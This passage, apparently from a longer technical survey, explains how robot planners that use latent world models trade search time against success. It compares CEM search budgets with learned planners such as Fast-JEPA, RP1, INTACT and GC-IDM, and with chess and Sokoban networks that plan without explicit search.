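A more basic limit is that the scorer measures whether a predicted scene is coherent, not whether the task is progressing. An accurate prediction of the robot dropping a cup could receive an excellent score.

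## Time limits and replacing search with a trained network

A cup sliding at 20 centimetres per second moves 15 centimetres while a robot spends three quarters of a second searching for a plan, so the plan is based on an out-of-date image. The robot can stand still while it searches or continue with its previous plan, but either can make it miss the cup. A faster search reduces this problem, and a network that outputs good actions directly can almost remove it.

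### How long a plan takes

A graphics processor can evaluate a round's candidates in parallel, but the steps of a plan and the rounds of CEM have to follow one another. As an approximation,

planning time = fixed time + R × H × ⌈N / P⌉ × t

where R is the number of rounds, H is the horizon in model steps, N is the number of candidates per round, P is the number of candidates the processor can evaluate at once, and t is the time for one batch of predictions. The brackets mean rounding up.

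By default, LeWorldModel's CEM planner uses 300 candidates, a horizon of five model steps and 30 rounds, which takes 45,000 predictions. Each model step covers a block of five actions, so a plan contains 25 actions. Suppose the processor can evaluate all 300 candidates in one batch, which takes 5 milliseconds. Without the fixed time, the search takes 30 rounds × 5 steps × 1 batch × 5 milliseconds = 750 milliseconds. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-JEPA*, measured about 730 milliseconds for this planner on a recent graphics processor.

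If the processor could evaluate only 100 candidates at once, the same search would take 2.25 seconds. If it could evaluate all 300 at once, halving the number of candidates would save no time, but halving the rounds or the horizon would halve the search time. Real processors slow down more gradually as batches grow, but calculations that must run one after another still limit the speed. A robot that makes 20 decisions per second has 50 milliseconds for each, enough at this speed for ten batches in a row, which allows two rounds with a horizon of five.

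### How many rounds are enough

Developers often use the same search budget for every model and task. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for smaller budgets that would keep the success rate within two percentage points of the original. They tested 16 combinations of model and task. The table shows the budgets their method chose for three of the five models, as a share of the original 9,000 sequences.

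| Model | Push-T | Cube | Reacher | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 50% | 13.3% | 80% | 30% |
| Fast-LeWM, a faster variant | 26.7% | 13.3% | 80% | 50% |
| INTACT, which starts from a learned plan | 26.7% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

The average budget across all 16 combinations was 30% of the full search. No single budget would have suited them all, since 3.3% was enough for INTACT on Reacher but LeWorldModel needed 80% on the same task. INTACT succeeded in 100% of the final test episodes on Reacher with the smaller search, compared with 85% with the full search.

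To choose a budget, the method runs the small and the full search from the same starting states. An episode counts as "broken" if only the full search succeeds and "rescued" if only the small one does. From these counts, the method estimates the probability that the small search lowers the success rate by no more than two points. It accepts the budget if this probability reaches 95% and rejects it if the probability falls to 5%. Otherwise it runs more episodes, and if it still can't decide after 100, it tries the next larger budget.

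Comparing success rates alone would be less strict. On Cube with the PRISM model, a search with 300 sequences succeeded in 83 episodes and the full search in 85, which is within the tolerance. But the smaller search succeeded in ten episodes that the full search failed, and failed in twelve that the full search solved. This was weak evidence, and the estimated probability that the smaller search was truly within the tolerance was only 50%. With 600 sequences, the search gained 13 episodes and lost six relative to the full search, which raised the probability to 98%.

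On Push-T with INTACT, searches of 2,400 and 9,000 sequences both succeeded in 96% of the episodes used to choose the budget. The two searches chose different first actions in all 100 episodes, so a small search can do as well as a larger one without finding the same plan. Two episodes succeeded only with the smaller search and two only with the larger one.

The test can also accept a budget too early because it checks the results after 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 episodes, which gives an inadequate budget several chances to pass by luck. In two runs on Push-T, it accepted a budget after 20 episodes, when the probability was about 96%. Those probabilities fell to 51% and 80% once Li and colleagues included all 100 episodes. In the final tests on new episodes, 14 of the 16 combinations stayed within two points of the full search. The largest drop was six points, for Fast-LeWM on Push-T.

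Li and colleagues also found that common planners re-encode the current image and the goal image in every round, although neither changes during a search. Encoding them once and reusing the result gives exactly the same plan. For Fast-LeWM on Push-T, this reduced the time for a batch of 30-round searches from 11.5 seconds to 4.7. Each additional round took about 0.36 seconds without reuse and 0.14 with it, so re-encoding the two images had taken more time than processing the candidates. Searches with only one round were no faster, because there was nothing to reuse.

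### Predicting only the end of a plan

Another way to save time is to make the number of model calls per plan independent of the horizon. LeWorldModel predicts one step at a time, feeding each prediction back in until the end of the plan. Fast-JEPA's model takes the current state and the whole action sequence and predicts the final state in one call. The final state is enough to score a plan when the score is that state's distance from a goal image.

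Fast-JEPA also starts its search from a good guess. A small network outputs the first block of actions, the world model predicts the resulting state, and the network outputs the next block from that state. CEM then samples 64 candidates around this plan in each of two rounds. This takes 133 predictions, compared with 45,000 for LeWorldModel's default search. About seven batches of predictions have to run one after another, compared with 150 for LeWorldModel.

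On the four standard tasks in the table above, Fast-JEPA succeeded in 96.5% of episodes and took 10.9 milliseconds per plan. LeWorldModel with CEM succeeded in 82.4%. In a separate comparison of Fast-JEPA's parts, the proposed plan mattered more than the search:

| Version | Success | Planning time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed plan only | 93.8% | 5.5 ms |
| Search only | 68.2% | 5.3 ms |
| Both, predicting step by step | 96.1% | 20.5 ms |
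| Both, predicting only the end | 96.3% | 10.8 ms |

Zhang and colleagues also tested planners under a time limit that covered planning and acting. On Cube, the agent had 1.25 seconds and each action took 0.05 seconds, so an agent that planned instantly could take 25 actions. LeWorldModel's search took 0.76 seconds, which left time for nine actions, while Fast-JEPA had time for 24. Averaged over four tasks, Fast-JEPA succeeded in 87.7% of episodes and LeWorldModel in 12.3%.

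These deadlines leave very little room for planning. Three of the four allow exactly 25 actions if no time is spent planning, and in the standard versions of the tasks the goal is 25 steps away. A slower planner would do much better with a few more seconds. Still, even a short delay can do serious harm when there is no slack, as losing just two or three actions sharply reduced success on Cube.

### Learning how to revise a plan

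CEM revises its plans by the same fixed rule in every search. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) trains a network to revise them instead. This is a form of amortisation, which means training a network to produce what a search would otherwise have to find. Its planner, RP1, still uses the world model when acting, but needs only nine predicted sequences per decision, compared with 9,000 for CEM.

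RP1 starts with a plan of zeros and repeats three steps:

1. The world model predicts where the current plan leads.
2. A value function estimates how many steps would remain from there to the goal, and its derivative gives the effect of changing each action.
3. The planner network receives the plan, the value and the derivatives, and outputs a change to the whole plan.

In symbols, the update is

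new plan = clip(plan + f(plan, value, derivatives))

where f is the network and clip keeps the actions within a fixed range. Ordinary gradient descent would always follow the derivatives. The network can learn when to follow them and when to do something else. Training runs the whole series of revisions through the frozen world model and adjusts f so that the final plan gets a better value.

On Cube with LeWorldModel, RP1 succeeded in 92.7% of episodes, compared with 80.0% for CEM with the same value function. An agent that did nothing would have succeeded in 56%, because some episodes start with the cube close enough to its goal. On TwoRoom with goals 100 steps away, RP1 reached 99.3% and CEM 73.0%. CEM reached only 13.3% there when it scored plans by distance in latent space, so part of the improvement came from the value function.

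RP1 planned 13 times as fast as CEM for one robot and 67 times as fast for 50 robots sharing a processor. These speedups are smaller than the thousandfold reduction in predicted sequences because the processor evaluates many of CEM's candidates in parallel. CEM also needs less search than the figure of 9,000 sequences suggests. Li and colleagues found 1,200 sufficient for LeWorldModel on Cube, although they scored plans differently.

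RP1 can learn to exploit errors in the world model. In some failed Cube episodes, the gripper missed the cube, but the model predicted that the cube would stick to the gripper. Sommer and Schilling collected such failures, trained the model further on them and then retrained the planner. The success rate rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWorldModel and from 85.3% to 93.3% with PLDM. Unlike CEM, RP1 needs retraining for each new world model and each goal distance.

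*LePlanner* (2026) also learns its search procedure during training and uses a frozen world model. *LeFlow* (2026) learns from recordings how to generate whole paths through the latent space. It then checks the proposed actions in the original model.

### From two images straight to an action

The fastest methods learn which action leads from the current image towards the goal image. *INTACT* (Sun, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trains an action network together with the encoder and world model. Each recorded action is used as a training example twice, with the network receiving first the change in latent state that the action produced, and then the difference between the current state and a goal several steps later.

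The immediate change an action causes identifies that action more precisely, but the agent can't know this change before acting. It does know how its current state differs from the goal, though reaching the goal may take many actions. Training on both worked best. With one encoder for all four tasks, the average success rate was 91.2% with both, 84.9% with only distant goals and 68.2% with only immediate changes.

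When acting, the network chooses a block of five actions, the world model predicts the next state, and the network chooses the next block. A small CEM search around the resulting plan is optional. The table shows averages over the same four tasks, with a separate model for each task.

| Method | Candidates | Planning time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM without the action network | 9,000 | 1,650 ms | 80.9% |
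| CEM starting from INTACT's plan | 9,000 | 1,480 ms | 94.6% |
| INTACT without search | 0 | 3.9–4.8 ms | 95.6% |
| INTACT with a small search | 384 | 203 ms | 96.6% |

The small search helped mainly on Push-T, where it raised success from 87.4% to 91.6%. When tasks shared an encoder, the small search lowered average success from 91.2% to 90.5%. A large search could do more harm. In a second evaluation on Reacher, INTACT succeeded 97.1% of the time without search and 90.3% with 9,000 candidates, even though the search started from the network's plan. The candidates covered a wide range of actions, so the search could replace a good plan with one that the model overrated.

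Zhang and colleagues measured planning times of 10.9 milliseconds for Fast-JEPA and 26 milliseconds for INTACT, and report that Fast-JEPA is 2.4 times as fast. But Sun and colleagues report a time for INTACT that is less than half of Fast-JEPA's. The two groups used different processors and may not have timed the same parts of the process, so their results don't show which method is faster.

INTACT also transferred from simulation to a real robot arm, where it pressed a bell in 24 of 40 trials without further training, while LeWorldModel almost never succeeded. Some of the difference comes from how often the robot could correct itself, because INTACT took a new image after each block of actions and LeWorldModel carried out several blocks between images.

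*Latent Geometry Beyond Search* adds an action network to a trained LeWorldModel. The network, GC-IDM, receives the current state, the goal and the number of steps remaining, and outputs one action. Training GC-IDM takes about 20 minutes per task on one graphics processor. In tests with 200 episodes per task, it did much better than CEM on Cube (98.7% against 67.0%) and Reacher (99.7% against 70.3%), and about equally well on Push-T (84.2% against 82.5%).

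GC-IDM's individual predictions can be poor. On TwoRoom, they explained only about 20% of the variation in the recorded actions, yet the agent always reached the goal. The agent takes a new image after every action, so it only has to move in roughly the right direction each time. CEM, by contrast, carried out 25 actions between images.

The paper reports that GC-IDM makes planning 100 to 130 times faster when planning for 50 or 200 simulated episodes at once. The speedup is smaller for a single robot, because more of the processor is free to evaluate CEM's candidates. The times that Zhang and colleagues measured for one agent work out to about 5.7 milliseconds per action for GC-IDM and 29 for CEM, a factor of five. GC-IDM also spreads its computation evenly across actions, whereas with CEM the robot waits 730 milliseconds before each block of 25 actions.

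INTACT and GC-IDM can beat CEM because they learn from recorded demonstrations of a skilled controller in similar situations, not from CEM itself. CEM uses those recordings only indirectly, through the model. The results therefore show that a network trained on good demonstrations can replace this particular search, but not that the network has learned everything a better search could find.

### Chess and Sokoban without an explicit search

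Chess gives a clearer example of amortisation, because a network can learn directly from the results of a search. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess program Stockfish to score the legal moves in positions from 10 million games, which gave about 15 billion training examples. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these scores. To play, the network scores each legal move in the current position and plays the one with the highest predicted score, without searching through possible replies.

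The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level, but programs that searched were still stronger. The network also had trouble finishing won games, because it rated many moves as almost certain wins and its ratings did not favor the quickest. The researchers let Stockfish choose the move in some of these positions. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) later described a network that matched this one's strength with about a thirtieth of the computation per move, by representing the board differently.

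A network may look ahead internally even when it doesn't search a tree. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source program. In positions with a single clear best line of play, a simple classifier could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Changing the activity linked to future moves also affected the move the network chose. But the network passes every position through the same number of layers, so it can't use more computation on difficult ones.

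Recurrent networks can use extra computation time because they apply the same layers repeatedly. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, by trial and error, with no separate world model or search procedure. The network solved more levels when it was given extra computation steps before its first move. Improving with extra computation is typical of planning, but this result doesn't show what the network does during those steps.

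*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* provided more direct evidence in 2025. The researchers could predict from the network's activity whether the agent would later push a box off each square of the board, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed a route for each box. The routes improved with extra computation. When the researchers altered the activity to represent a different route, the agent often followed it. The network began forming these plans at about the same point in training as it began to benefit from extra steps.

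*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues) describes part of the mechanism. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and drops the weaker ones. This resembles a classical search from both ends, except that the network considers each box largely separately.

A trained network can therefore contain something close to a search, and can use extra time when acting. The evidence comes from small puzzles with fixed rules and a few possible moves. A developer can't replace the rules such a network has learned, because they are spread through the same weights that determine its moves.

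### When goals or dynamics change

In Hex, ten times as much training replaced about fifteen times as much search, but only for the game the agents had trained on. Replacing search with a network is riskier if the task can change, even in simple ways. GC-IDM's success on Push-T fell from 94% for goals five steps away to 70% for goals 50 steps away. It also fell from 93% to 75% when the agent had 100 steps to finish instead of 25, because the network had never trained with more than 50 steps remaining.

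Zhang and colleagues tested larger changes with a benchmark called DynaGoal, in which the world keeps moving while the agent plans. They used models trained only on the original tasks. In Push-T, the target drifts and then reverses. In Reacher and Cube, the target jumps to a new place partway through, and the agent has to reach both places. In TwoRoom, the doorway keeps moving.

| Method | Push-T | Reacher | Cube | TwoRoom | Average |
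|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel with CEM | 0% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| GC-IDM | 1% | 7% | 8% | 39% | 14% |
| INTACT without search | 51% | 73% | 56% | 45% | 56% |
| INTACT with a small search | 36% | 49% | 15% | 41% | 35% |
| Fast-JEPA | 57% | 81% | 72% | 85% | 74% |

On the original tasks, the last four methods were within one percentage point of each other. Their results differed widely on the changed tasks, but whether a method used search didn't fully explain the differences. INTACT did worse with search than without it, although both versions used the same trained weights. Searching took about 90 milliseconds longer, and any improvement in the plans didn't make up for the delay.

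Fast-JEPA must have led in TwoRoom because its plans were better, not because it was faster. Fast-JEPA took 13 milliseconds per plan and INTACT without search took 25, both much shorter than one 100-millisecond step of the task. Either Fast-JEPA's search or the way it trains its model could explain the better plans. INTACT's own search did not help in TwoRoom, so the model may matter more. Testing Fast-JEPA's proposed plan without search under the same changes would help separate the two explanations, but Zhang and colleagues report that comparison only for the original tasks.

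GC-IDM also did badly in the deadline tests, with an average success rate of 12%. Lost time explains some of this, because GC-IDM plans before every action. But in TwoRoom, GC-IDM and INTACT with its small search both had time for 23 actions, and GC-IDM succeeded 30% of the time while INTACT succeeded 93%. One possible reason is that GC-IDM chooses its action partly by how many steps remain. The tests allowed up to 50 steps, and if the network received that number, it may have chosen actions that would reach the goal too slowly.

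When Zhang and colleagues imposed fixed delays of up to 800 milliseconds on the changing tasks, success fell sharply on Reacher and Cube and more gradually on Push-T. Fast-JEPA did best at every delay on all the tasks except Cube. Slow cameras or communication can still hurt a fast planner, because its plan starts from an old image.

Search had a clearer advantage in the new mazes that Sobal and colleagues tested, and their planner could also flee from a pursuer once they reversed its cost function. INTACT and GC-IDM can accept a new goal image, but they have no cost function to reverse. Sun and colleagues note that INTACT learned only from successful demonstrations, so it may not recover if it strays far from them. Where some demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, its network may average the two routes and head for the obstacle.

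The DynaGoal tests move goals and doorways but do not change the physics. If an object became heavier or a floor more slippery, a planner with the old model would also make wrong predictions. Once the model was corrected, CEM could use it at its next decision, while RP1 would first need retraining, as it did after Sommer and Schilling corrected the model's errors about grasping. Even a planner that keeps CEM may need adjustment, because the search budgets that Li and colleagues chose may be too small once the goals or dynamics change.
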